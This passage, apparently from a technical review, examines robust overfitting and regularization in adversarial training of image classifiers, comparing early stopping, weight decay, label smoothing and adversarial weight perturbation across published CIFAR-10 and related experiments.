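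TRADES had already benefited from early stopping, because its published code ended training after 76 epochs, one epoch after the learning rate dropped. When Rice and colleagues trained it to convergence, its robust error rose to 50.6%. The earlier comparison had compared a network stopped near its best point with one trained for too long.

According to the *robust overfitting* repository, the early-stopped PGD network ranked fifth in April 2020 among the CIFAR-10 defences that Croce and Hein had evaluated with AutoAttack, and first among those that used no extra data. This ranking supports the conclusion under a stricter attack.

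### The learning-rate schedule

In the CIFAR-10 runs, the robust error reaches its minimum soon after the learning rate first drops, but robust overfitting also occurred with all four gentler schedules that Rice and colleagues tried on a ResNet-18. These were a reduction in ten small steps over 500 epochs, a linear decline, a cosine-shaped decline, and a cyclic schedule in which the rate rises and then falls. The curves were smoother, but every alternative had a worse best checkpoint than the schedule with sudden drops.

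They also varied the timing and size of the sudden drop in learning rate. The best robust error was 46.7% with the normal settings, 46.9% to 47.4% when the drop came between epochs 60 and 90, and 46.0% when the rate dropped to 0.006 instead of 0.01. None of these changes prevented robust error from rising later.

With a higher initial learning rate of 0.3, the best robust error was worse, at 48.7%. But in the log from *robust overfitting*, the error rose by only about 1.2 points by epoch 149, to an average of 49.9% over the last five epochs. Run B, which had the usual initial rate, ended at 51.0% after the same number of epochs. The network with the higher rate lost less robustness later partly because it had fitted its training data less closely, with a robust training error of 43% against 34% for Run B.

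Robust overfitting doesn't require a drop in the learning rate. On SVHN it began before any drop, and with ℓ2 attacks it began after the ninth epoch. Rice and colleagues suggest that the initial rate of 0.01 was already low enough. If so, robust overfitting depends on training for a long time at a low rate, and the drop on CIFAR-10 marks the start of that period.

Short training schedules can hide robust overfitting. FGSM training for 50 epochs with a cyclic learning rate ended at a robust error of 53.2%, about as good as the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run. The last checkpoint was also close to the best one, but only because the researchers had chosen a suitable number of epochs in advance, which is a form of early stopping. With more epochs robust overfitting returned, and with fewer the network was undertrained.

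### Wider networks and double descent

Training for longer and using a larger network both let a model fit its data more closely. The second half of the double-descent curve suggests that larger networks generalize better, so it is surprising that longer training does harm. Rice and colleagues tested training length and network size separately by training wide ResNets with width factors from 1 to 20, where a higher factor means more channels in each layer.

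As network width increased, the final robust error followed a double-descent curve, falling, then rising, then falling again beyond a width factor of about 5. The peak appeared well before the networks could fit all the attacked training images, unlike the usual peak in ordinary training.

More width improved both checkpoints but did not close the gap between them:

| Width factor | Robust error, final | Robust error, best | Gap |
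|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4 | 43.2 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 7.0 |

Doubling the width, which roughly quadruples the number of parameters, lowered the final robust error by 2.6 points, while early stopping lowered the narrower network's error by 8.2 points without adding any parameters. The much smaller ResNet-18, stopped early on a validation set, had a robust error of 46.9%, lower than that of the widest network trained to convergence.

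This is the paper's most direct evidence on the claim about overparameterization. Extra parameters improve robustness, so size itself does not cause the damage. But they don't replace early stopping, even in a network far larger than the one that already overfits. The experiment stopped at a factor of 20 because the researchers' hardware could not handle a larger network, and it covers only CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks.

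Test loss can follow a similar curve as the amount of training data grows. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) proves that, in certain models, the effect of more training examples depends on the strength of the attack. Under a weak attack, more examples always lower the test loss. Under a medium attack, the loss can fall, rise and fall again as examples are added. Under a strong attack, more examples only raise the loss beyond some point. This differs from robust overfitting, in which the data stay the same and only the length of training changes.

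### Other regularizers compared with early stopping

If the problem is overfitting, other remedies for overfitting ought to help as well. Rice and colleagues tried five on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ attacks:

- An ℓ1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, which pushes many weights towards zero.
- An ℓ2 penalty does the same with the squared weights.
- Cutout hides a random square of each training image.
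- Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion.
- The fifth method adds 500,000 extra images without human labels. An ordinary classifier labels them, and they make up half of every training batch.

For each of the first four, the researchers searched over a range of strengths and reported the one that worked best. The errors are in percent:

| Method | Robust, final | Robust, best | Standard, final | Standard, best |
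|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation data | 46.9 | 46.7 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 53.0 | 48.6 | 15.9 | 15.4 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 51.4 or 55.2 | 46.4 | 15.7 | 14.9 |
| Cutout | 48.8 | 46.7 | 16.8 | 16.4 |
| Mixup | 49.1 | 46.3 | 23.3 | 19.0 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 47.1 | 40.2 | 23.0 | 17.2 |

The two values for the ℓ2 penalty come from an inconsistency in the preprint, which gives 55.2% in the main text and 51.4% in the appendix. The gap printed beside the appendix value is 8.8 points, which fits 55.2%. But the text calls ℓ2 the best explicit penalty, which is true only if the value is 51.4%, since ℓ1 reached 53.0%. The proceedings version by Rice and colleagues doesn't resolve this, because it repeats 55.2%, misprints the gap as 55.2 too, and gives the best penalty strength as 0.005 in one place and 0.05 in another. With either value, the ℓ2 penalty does worse than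 early stopping.

The released code gives another reason to doubt this row. Choosing the ℓ2 option splits the network's parameters into two groups, and the learning-rate schedule in *robust overfitting* updates only the first. The second group, which holds the biases and the parameters that rescale signals between layers, stays at a rate of 0.1 throughout. If the published runs used this code, they changed the learning rates as well as the penalty, and their final errors may understate how much a strong ℓ2 penalty can help. The comparison with ℓ1 is also uneven, because the ℓ1 penalty was added to the usual weight decay of 0.0005, while the ℓ2 penalty replaced it.

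None of the first four methods matched early stopping when training ran to convergence. Weak penalties left the robust overfitting in place. Strong penalties removed it only by preventing the network from learning much, which left its training and test errors equally high. Cutout slowed the rise in robust error, and larger squares slowed it more. Mixup came closest to stopping the rise, but its standard error ended at 23.3%.

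We can't determine from these results how much each method helped, because the table has no row for a ResNet-18 trained for the full 200 epochs without any of them. A rough comparison is possible using the logs from Run B, which used only the usual weight decay and augmentation. After 150 epochs, it had a robust error of about 51% and a standard error of 16.7%. Compared with Run B, cutout lowered the final robust error by about 2 points and barely changed the standard error.

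Early stopping gives at least 4.5 percentage points higher robust accuracy than training to convergence with an ℓ2 penalty, but its standard accuracy is 2.5 points lower (81.8% compared with 84.3%).

The "best" columns give the results of combining early stopping with another method. With an ℓ2 penalty, the best checkpoint has almost the same robust error as early stopping alone (46.4% against 46.7%), but its standard error is 14.9% instead of 18.2%. Cutout leaves the robust error at 46.7% and lowers the standard error by 1.8 points. The additional regularization therefore helps standard accuracy more than robust accuracy, the reverse of the claim. Part of the difference is probably noise, because the standard error can change by more than a point between neighbouring epochs. Still, these experiments support the claim for early stopping but not for regularization in general.

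Extra images were the only addition that made early stopping much more effective, lowering the best robust error by 6.5 points and the standard error by 1.0. Rice and colleagues attribute the large gap between the final and best robust error to fluctuation rather than overfitting. The robust error ranged over almost 10 points between epochs without rising steadily. Sampling error with 10,000 test images is only about half a point, so the checkpoints really did differ, and it was still worth picking a good one.

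### Catastrophic overfitting

A different failure, called catastrophic overfitting, occurs in single-step training. A network trained with FGSM learns to resist that one attack but loses nearly all its robustness to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. The network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training, so the training log did not show the drop.

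Robust overfitting is slower and much less complete than catastrophic overfitting, and it happens with the same attack in training and testing. As Rice and colleagues point out, a stronger attack on the training images exposes catastrophic overfitting, because the network has adapted to a weak attack. Robust overfitting shows up only on held-out images.

The same network can suffer from either catastrophic or robust overfitting. With an FGSM step of 10/255, the CIFAR-10 network eventually overfitted catastrophically. Rice and colleagues prevented this collapse by reducing the step to 7/255, but the robust error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. A weak training attack therefore cannot fully explain robust overfitting.

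### Later observations

Other researchers have seen the same rise in robust error with different training setups. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) replaces the usual optimizer with Muon, a newer one, and trains against several kinds of perturbation limit at once. Muon speeds up early training, but the last checkpoint can still be much less robust than the best one. The paper recommends choosing the checkpoint by robust accuracy on validation data. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) already does this, running PGD attacks on a validation set after every epoch.

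The effect isn't inevitable, however. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that networks trained with BETA-AT, a method in which the attacker and the network optimize different quantities, finish training about as robust as they were at their best. BETA-AT's best checkpoint is comparable to those of PGD training and TRADES, so its advantage appears when training isn't stopped early. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* changes the activation function instead. With the usual ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, robust test error on CIFAR-10 rises after the first learning rate drop, but with SiLU, a smooth alternative, robust test loss keeps falling.

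Robust overfitting also depends on the strength of the attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares ℓ∞ limits of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and finds that robust overfitting is more severe at the larger limits than at 2/255. This fits the contrast with ordinary training, which is adversarial training with a limit of zero.

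## Does weight decay affect robust accuracy more than standard accuracy?

In adversarially trained networks, weight decay usually affects robust accuracy more than standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 can add almost 8 points of robust accuracy under PGD but less than 1 point of standard accuracy. In some settings, however, both accuracies move together, and in a few, standard accuracy gains more.

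Rice and colleagues found that a stronger ℓ2 penalty barely improved their best checkpoint. They started at 0.0005 and increased the penalty by factors of ten, so they did not test smaller values.

### Values below 0.0005

Pang and colleagues compared the training settings of 21 published methods for CIFAR-10 and found three common values of weight decay: 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005. They then trained two wide ResNets with each value for 110 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD. The comparison therefore measures what weight decay adds to early stopping. Accuracies are in percent:

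| Network | Weight decay | Standard | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width factor 10 | 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| Width factor 10 | 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| Width factor 10 | 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| Width factor 20 | 0.0001 | 86.21 | 49.74 | 47.58 |
| Width factor 20 | 0.0002 | 86.73 | 51.39 | 49.03 |
| Width factor 20 | 0.0005 | 86.97 | 57.57 | 53.26 |

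Raising weight decay from the smallest value to the largest increases robust accuracy by 7.2 and 7.8 points under PGD but only 5.8 and 5.7 under AutoAttack, so PGD somewhat overstates the benefit. Standard accuracy rises by 0.2 and 0.8 points. Among the weight-decay experiments, this is the clearest evidence that weight decay affects robust accuracy more than standard accuracy.

The timing of the learning-rate drop could have caused part of the gap. With little weight decay, the networks learned faster at first but began to overfit before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, so an earlier drop might have helped them. Pang and colleagues repeated the runs with weight decay of 0.0001 and 0.0002, moving the drops to epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting began. Standard accuracy matched that of the network with 0.0005, but robust accuracy was still lower.

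They also trained the narrower network on ordinary images with different values of weight decay, and its final standard accuracy was similar each time. Over this range, then, weight decay has little effect on standard accuracy, with or without adversarial training. However, every adversarial run in the table used some weight decay, so these runs don't show how much standard accuracy would change without it.

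The contrast was weaker with some other kinds of adversarial training. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when weight decay rises from 0.0002 to 0.0005 in the network with width factor 10. FastAT is a short single-step method, and FreeAT saves time by using each gradient computation for both the attack and the weight update.

| Training method | Standard | AutoAttack |
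|---|---|---|
| PGD | −0.07 | +3.47 |
| TRADES | −0.46 | +2.89 |
| FreeAT | +0.75 | +1.42 |
| FastAT | +0.74 | +1.07 |

Pang and colleagues conclude that their observations carry over to FastAT and FreeAT. Robust accuracy does gain more than standard accuracy with both methods, but the difference is only 0.3 points for FastAT. FastAT ran for 15 epochs and FreeAT for 24, which may have been too few for much robust overfitting, so weight decay may have had less of it to prevent.

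Weight decay also complicates the comparison between TRADES and early-stopped PGD training. Rice and colleagues trained their PGD network, which slightly outperformed the published TRADES result, with a weight decay of 0.0005, while the TRADES code used 0.0002. When Pang and colleagues used 0.0005 for both methods, TRADES again had higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack (53.83% against 52.19%), although its standard accuracy was 2 points lower. Plain PGD training had therefore caught up partly because of its higher weight decay, not only because of early stopping.

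### A sweep on both sides of 0.0005

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, tested a narrower range of values on a different kind of network. Each stage of their network runs four types of building block side by side and learns how much weight to give each one's output. They trained a version with 20.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks:

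| Weight decay | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 82.50 | 48.28 |
| 0.0004 | 85.00 | 49.69 |
| 0.0005 | 85.39 | 54.14 |
| 0.0006 | 84.06 | 52.67 |
| 0.0007 | 83.75 | 49.69 |

Robust accuracy varies by 5.9 points and standard accuracy by 2.9. Both peak at a weight decay of 0.0005, so here the right amount of weight decay helps standard accuracy too. Standard accuracy rises more than robust accuracy between 0.0003 and 0.0004, but almost all of the gain between 0.0004 and 0.0005 is in robust accuracy.

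The peak is surprisingly sharp for such small changes. Random variation probably doesn't explain it, since Du and colleagues averaged over three runs, and at 0.0005 the standard deviation was only 0.1 points for robust accuracy and 0.2 for standard accuracy. But they used 0.0005 in all their other experiments on CIFAR-10, so the rest of the training recipe may suit that value especially well. They also used each network's checkpoint from one epoch after the first learning-rate drop, which disadvantages any value that needs a different stopping time. They tested the other values only with PGD, so it is unclear how much of the peak would remain under AutoAttack.

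### Adaptive weight decay

*Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, 2022) began by searching a much wider range of weight decay values, from 0.00005 to 0.005. Small values led to robust overfitting, and large ones kept the network from fitting the attacked training images at all. Even with the best value, 0.00089, robust validation loss rose towards the end of training.

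They proposed changing the strength of weight decay at every training step. Let w be the network's weights, g the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on attacked images, η the learning rate and c a constant that the researcher chooses. Each step computes

λ = c ‖g‖ / ‖w‖

and then updates the weights:

w ← w − η ( g + λw )

The decay term λw has length c‖g‖, so with c = 0.022 it is always 2.2% as long as the gradient. If the weights have norm 20 and the gradient has norm 1, λ is 0.0011. If the gradient's norm later shrinks to 0.1, λ falls to 0.00011. Ordinary weight decay keeps λ the same however small the gradient becomes. In practice the method averages λ slightly over successive steps, and it adds almost no computation to training.

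Ghiasi and colleagues compared this method with the best fixed weight decay on six data sets, including Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and Flowers (photographs of flower species). They tuned both methods for robust accuracy, used held-out images to decide when to stop training early, and tested with AutoAttack at a limit of 8/255.

| Data | Standard, fixed | Standard, adaptive | Robust, fixed | Robust, adaptive |
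|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.31 | 87.08 | 45.19 | 50.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.15 | 61.39 | 22.53 | 27.15 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.87 | 48.46 | 16.73 | 19.74 |
| SVHN | 92.04 | 93.04 | 44.16 | 47.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.96 | 85.42 | 78.73 | 79.24 |
| Flowers | 90.98 | 90.39 | 32.35 | 39.22 |

Weight decay improves robust accuracy more than standard accuracy on five of the six data sets. The clearest case is Flowers, where it raises robust accuracy by 6.9 points and slightly lowers standard accuracy. The exception is Fashion-MNIST, where standard accuracy rises by 1.5 points and robust accuracy by 0.5.

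The CIFAR-10 result is hard to reconcile with a "negligible" effect on standard risk. Standard accuracy rises by 2.8 points, more than half the robust gain of 4.8. In relative terms, standard error falls more than robust error does, by 18% (from 15.7% to 12.9%) compared with 9% (from 54.8% to 50.0%). Pang and colleagues' results are easier to reconcile with that claim, since the larger weight decay cuts robust error by 11% and standard error by 1% in their narrower network.

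Part of the gain in standard accuracy comes from the choice of baseline. Ghiasi and colleagues chose its fixed weight decay for robustness, so another value might have given higher standard accuracy. In separate experiments on CIFAR-100, fixed values of 0.0005 and 0.00158 gave nearly the same AutoAttack accuracy (22.5% and 22.4%), but standard accuracy differed far more (60.2% and 56.5%).

The fixed baseline on CIFAR-10 was also weak. Pang and colleagues' network with a fixed weight decay of 0.0005 reached 52.19% under AutoAttack, higher than the adaptive network's 50.03%, though it had a few more layers and trained on all the training images, whereas Ghiasi and colleagues held out a tenth of them. Ghiasi and colleagues also lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, which produced a worse best checkpoint than sudden drops in Rice and colleagues' experiments. The adaptive method may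 therefore partly make up for a poor schedule. When training lasted only 50 epochs, its advantage on CIFAR-10 shrank to 1.5 points of robust accuracy and 0.6 of standard accuracy.

### How the effect changes with the attack

Ghiasi and colleagues repeated the comparison with different perturbation limits, using the same limit for training and testing. The table gives the gain, in points, from replacing the best fixed weight decay with the adaptive method:

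| Limit | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| 4/255 | +0.3 | +2.3 | +2.1 | +2.2 |
| 6/255 | +1.3 | +3.7 | +1.6 | +3.9 |
| 8/255 | +3.3 | +4.9 | +5.1 | +4.0 |
| 16/255 | +1.5 | +3.7 | +3.2 | +2.4 |

At the smallest limit, the choice between fixed and adaptive weight decay hardly affects either accuracy. It also makes no clear difference in ordinary training, where the limit is zero. At a learning rate of 0.1, fixed and adaptive weight decay gave standard accuracies of 96.3% and 96.0% on CIFAR-10, and 80.5% and 80.7% on CIFAR-100.

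Both gains are larger with stronger attacks, although the increase isn't steady. This suggests that weight decay barely changes standard accuracy under ordinary or weak adversarial training, but can change it when the network has to fit strongly perturbed images. On CIFAR-100, standard accuracy gains more than robust accuracy at the two largest perturbation limits.

Adaptive weight decay helps only when the network overfits. On ImageNet, Ghiasi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with FreeAT at a perturbation limit of 4/255, and the network underfitted its training data. The most robust network with fixed weight decay had 26.7% robust and 55.0% standard accuracy, and the most robust one with adaptive weight decay had 26.8% and 56.3%. The gain in standard accuracy is probably noise, since neighbouring settings of the adaptive method differed by more than 2 points.

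### Weight decay as a change in the learning rate

On CIFAR-10, the adaptive method produced weights with a norm of 7.1, compared with 35.6 for fixed weight decay. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the smaller weights might have contributed to the network's robustness. But they may not have made the network simpler, because most modern image classifiers contain normalization layers, which make the size of the weights almost irrelevant to what the network computes.

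Batch normalization takes each signal a layer produces, subtracts its average over the current batch of images, and divides by its standard deviation. If all the layer's weights double, the signal and its standard deviation both double, so the changes cancel. The network gives the same answers as before, whether or not the images are attacked.

The size of the weights still affects how fast the network learns, in two ways. When the weights are twice as large, a change of a given size alters the output only half as much, so the gradient is half as large. A step of a given length also turns a weight vector of twice the length by only half the angle, and only its direction matters. Together, these effects make learning four times slower. The effective learning rate is therefore proportional to

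η / ‖w‖²

Weight decay keeps ‖w‖ small, which keeps the effective learning rate high. If the fivefold difference between 35.6 and 7.1 applied equally to every normalized layer, the adaptive network would have an effective learning rate about 25 times higher at the same nominal rate.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, tested how much of weight decay's benefit comes from this effect in ordinary training. Without weight decay, the effective learning rate of a 32-layer ResNet's first layer fell tenfold in the first 50 epochs; with it, the rate stayed roughly constant until the scheduled drops. They then trained a network without weight decay but rescaled its weights after every epoch to match the norms in the network trained with weight decay. The rescaling left the network's predictions unchanged, yet closed almost the entire gap in test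 accuracy on CIFAR-100. Adding weight decay to the last layer, which has no batch normalization, closed the rest.

In the same study, weight decay raised the ResNet's standard accuracy from 92.95% to 95.14% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.61% to 77.73% on CIFAR-100, with data augmentation in both cases. These gains are much larger than those Hernández-García and König measured on a wide ResNet. Removing weight decay can therefore lower standard accuracy even when several nonzero values give similar results.

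All the adversarial sweeps share a confound, because increasing weight decay fivefold also changes the effective learning rate. D'Angelo and colleagues found that test error in ordinary training depended mainly on the product of learning rate and weight decay. Pang and colleagues' check with earlier learning-rate drops doesn't equalize the effective rates. Equalizing them would require repeating the rescaling experiment of Zhang, Wang and colleagues with adversarial training.

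When Rice and colleagues tripled the initial learning rate in one run, later overfitting fell but the best checkpoint became less robust. A higher rate is therefore not always better. However, their weight decay was already 0.0005, close to the best value in the other sweeps, so the run doesn't test whether a higher rate would help a network with too little weight decay. If a higher rate did help, the contrast between robust and standard accuracy would remain, but a penalty on large weights would no longer explain it.

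### Networks trained without adversarial examples

An ℓ2 penalty can also make a classifier more robust without adversarial training. In linear classifiers, which have no normalization to complicate matters, the reason is mostly geometric. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that data usually vary much more in some directions than in others. A classifier's boundary can tilt along a direction of low variance with almost no change in accuracy, but the tilt brings the boundary closer to the data.

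Suppose inputs have two features. The first is typically near 1 for the positive class and near −1 for the negative class, and the second is noise of about 0.01 in size. A classifier with weights (1, 0) uses only the first feature and is robust. If the training set also contains a positive example with features −0.1 and 0.01, this classifier gives it a score of −0.1, which has the wrong sign. Weights of (1, 20) give it a score of −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, which has the right sign.

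The new weights shift the scores of other inputs by only about 0.2, so most test inputs keep their labels. But the distance from a typical input to the boundary falls from 1 to 1/√401, or about 0.05, so an attacker needs a perturbation only a twentieth as large. The squared norm of the weights also grows from 1 to 401. Unless the ℓ2 penalty is very weak, fitting one example reduces the loss by less than this growth adds to the penalty, so training will leave the example misclassified. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) illustrates the same tradeoff with a single point that a regularized classifier does not fit.

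The earlier five-feature example did not explain why gradient descent would reach the fragile classifier. Here, it does so because that classifier removes the last bit of training error. Fitting that last bit greatly reduces robustness but lowers standard accuracy very little.

Tanay and Griffin also dispute Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that a large number of input features is enough to make linear classifiers fragile. More features increase the effect of a perturbation, but they also increase the classifier's ordinary output. To test this, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained linear support vector machines to separate 3s from 7s. At both sizes, the perturbations needed to fool the classifier were equally visible and the standard error was 2.7%. The regularization that protects against attack made this error on ordinary images higher than it would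 have been with less regularization.

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) measured this trade-off with logistic regression on the same digits. In Goodfellow and colleagues' original experiment, the classifier had 1.6% standard error and 99% error under an FGSM attack that could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. Adding an ℓ2 penalty, and starting from weights equal to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, cut the error under attack by 40 points to 59% and raised standard error by 2.4 points to 4%. A stronger ℓ2 penalty with random starting weights gave about 4% standard error and 64% error under attack, so the special starting weights were not essential.

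For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit exactly, so a stronger attack within that limit wouldn't have changed this result. An ℓ1 penalty did better still, with 43% error under attack and about the same standard error. That fits the formula for linear classifiers, in which the damage from an ℓ∞ attack is proportional to the ℓ1 norm of the weights.

Adversarial training lowered the error under attack to about 29%, with about 4% error on clean images. A much stronger ℓ1 penalty lowered the error under attack to 25%. Galloway and colleagues still preferred the ℓ2 penalty, because completely changing a few pixels defeated the adversarially trained classifier. The classifier with the ℓ2 penalty resisted both attacks reasonably well.

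Galloway and colleagues' case is weaker for neural networks. They trained a four-layer network with 185,000 parameters and no batch normalization on CIFAR-10. Weight decay usually added 3 to 6 points of accuracy under 20-step PGD at perturbation limits below 16/255, and lowered accuracy at larger limits. The training procedure appears to include PGD attacks for the last 200 of 250 epochs, so this is probably another result about adversarial training. The network was far smaller than those in the other experiments, and they chose its size so that regularization could stop it from memorizing images.

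They describe weight decay as apparently superior to adversarial training, but Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained wide ResNet was more accurate at the usual limit of 8/255 and remained so until the perturbations exceeded 40/255. The small network did better when the researchers swapped pixels at random. With 26% of pixels swapped, it classified 63.1% of images correctly, compared with 31.7% for the wide ResNet. This is weak evidence about robust risk, however, because random swaps are not chosen to find the worst case.

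More recent work on ordinary training finds that the answer depends on the attack. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) studied weight decay, learning rate, momentum and batch size on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with attackers who cannot see the network's weights. Query-based attacks repeatedly submit altered images and use the responses to refine the images. Transfer attacks compute a perturbation on a substitute network and apply it to the target. Raising the learning rate improved robustness to query-based attacks by up to 28%, while lowering it improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%.

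Zimmer and Karame attribute the difference to smoothness, or how gradually the loss changes with the input. Stronger regularization from these settings makes a network smoother, so an attacker needs a larger perturbation. But substitute networks are typically smooth too, and perturbations transfer more easily between similar networks. The transfer results do not contradict the claim about robust risk, because a failed transfer attack shows only that one perturbation computed on a substitute network didn't work. Query-based attacks search for perturbations using the target itself and come closer to the worst case, though they can still miss it when queries are limited.

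## Do other regularizers show the same difference?

Most other regularizers also raise robust accuracy in adversarially trained networks, but their effect on standard accuracy varies. Label smoothing and weight averaging usually leave it almost unchanged, so they show the same difference. Self-distillation can raise standard accuracy more than robust accuracy. Adversarial weight perturbation and CutMix raise standard accuracy in some networks and lower it in others.

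Unless stated otherwise, the experiments below use ℓ∞ attacks with a limit of 8/255, both in training and in testing.

### Label smoothing

An ordinary training label gives the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing spreads a small part of that probability over all K classes. *Measuring and Mitigating Local Instability in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives the formula

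new label = (1 − α) × old label + α / K

On CIFAR-10, label smoothing with α = 0.3 sets the target probability to 0.73 for the true class and 0.03 for each of the other nine. The network then cannot keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident.

Pang and colleagues tried four strengths of smoothing on two networks, with a weight decay of 0.0005 and early stopping throughout. Accuracies are in percent:

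| α | ResNet-18, standard | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Wide ResNet, standard | Wide ResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.52 | 48.51 | 86.07 | 52.19 |
| 0.1 | 82.69 | 48.76 | 85.96 | 52.74 |
| 0.2 | 82.73 | 49.20 | 86.09 | 53.00 |
| 0.3 | 82.51 | 49.24 | 85.99 | 52.70 |
| 0.4 | 82.39 | 48.83 | 86.19 | 52.71 |

Smoothing never changes standard accuracy by more than about 0.2 points, and it raises robust accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8. The direction fits the claim, but the gain is far smaller than the 5.8 points that the same wide ResNet gained from a larger weight decay. The gain from smoothing is probably not just noise, because when Pang and colleagues trained a TRADES network five times, the standard deviation was 0.10 points for accuracy under AutoAttack and 0.24 for standard accuracy.

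Pang and colleagues warn that label smoothing can cause gradient masking, in which a network looks robust because its gradients no longer guide the attack well. To check for this, they tested the ResNet-18 with other attacks. At α = 0.3, smoothing raised accuracy by 0.7 points against a 1,000-step PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss, but by only 0.3 when the attack used a different loss, and by 0.1 against an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. Under AutoAttack, the strictest of these tests, the gain was 0.7 points. Masking may exaggerate the benefit under some attacks, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it.

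### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial training perturbs the images. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, proposed perturbing the network's weights as well. Their method, AWP, solves

minimize over w ( max over v of the average over i of ( max over δᵢ in Δ of loss( f(xᵢ + δᵢ; w + v), yᵢ ) ) )

Here w stands for the weights and v for the perturbation added to them. Each image has its own δᵢ, but all the images share one v. In each layer, the norm of v can be at most a fraction γ of the norm of the weights, where γ is typically 0.5%.

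Each training step works as follows:

1. Attack the batch of images with PGD, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. Move the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss on the attacked batch.
3. Compute the gradient at these worse weights.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with that gradient.

Perturbing the weights adds about 8% to the training time. The direction of the perturbation matters a great deal. Random perturbations had almost no effect on robust accuracy until their norm exceeded 30% of the weights' norm, and still larger ones lowered it.

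Wu and colleagues compared AWP with plain PGD training on ResNet-18 networks, averaging five runs. The table shows the change in their reported accuracies with AWP, in percentage points, at the best checkpoints. They measured robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. The ℓ2 perturbation limit is 128/255.

| Data | Limit | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | +1.7 | +5.8 |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | +2.3 | +5.7 |
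| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | −3.6 | +2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | +0.6 | +3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | +2.4 | +4.3 |

Robust accuracy rises in every row, and in five of the six it changes more than standard accuracy does. But the change in standard accuracy is negligible only for CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks. Wu and colleagues suggest that AWP lowers standard accuracy on CIFAR because its photographs are more complicated than those of house numbers, and that ℓ2 attacks are easier to resist. Task difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since under ℓ2 attacks standard accuracy rises more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes.

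The drop in standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 also depends on the network. With PGD training, AWP lowered a wide ResNet's standard accuracy by only 0.5 points and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4. With TRADES, AWP raised the wide ResNet's standard accuracy by 0.7 points and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.1, from 53.08% to 56.17%. Part of this larger gain probably comes from a difference in weight decay. Wu and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005, but their baseline figure matches the published result for the original TRADES network, which was trained with 0.0002. Compared with the TRADES network that Pang and colleagues trained with 0.0005, AWP gains only about 2.3 points.

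Wu and colleagues also filled a gap in Rice and colleagues' comparison of regularizers, which had no ResNet-18 trained for the full 200 epochs without an added method. They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with such a baseline, again averaging five runs:

| Added method | Robust, best | Robust, final | Standard, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 44.4 | 84.6 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 52.0 | 48.8 | 83.4 |
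| ℓ2 penalty | 51.6 | 47.4 | 82.0 |
| Cutout | 52.8 | 50.4 | 83.5 |
| Mixup | 52.9 | 49.8 | 78.5 |
| AWP | 55.4 | 54.7 | 81.1 |

Without early stopping, all five methods raise robust accuracy and lower standard accuracy. Cutout has the best ratio of gain to loss, raising robust accuracy by 5.9 points and lowering standard accuracy by 1.1. AWP raises robust accuracy the most, by 10.3 points, and lowers standard accuracy by about 3.5. It is also the only method that clearly improves on early stopping. The best checkpoints from the other four are no more robust than the baseline's best checkpoint, within the variation between runs.

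### Flat minima

AWP is based on the idea that good networks lie in flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely raise it. The test loss is never quite the same function of the weights as the training loss. This mismatch can raise the test loss considerably in a sharp region but does little harm in a flat one.

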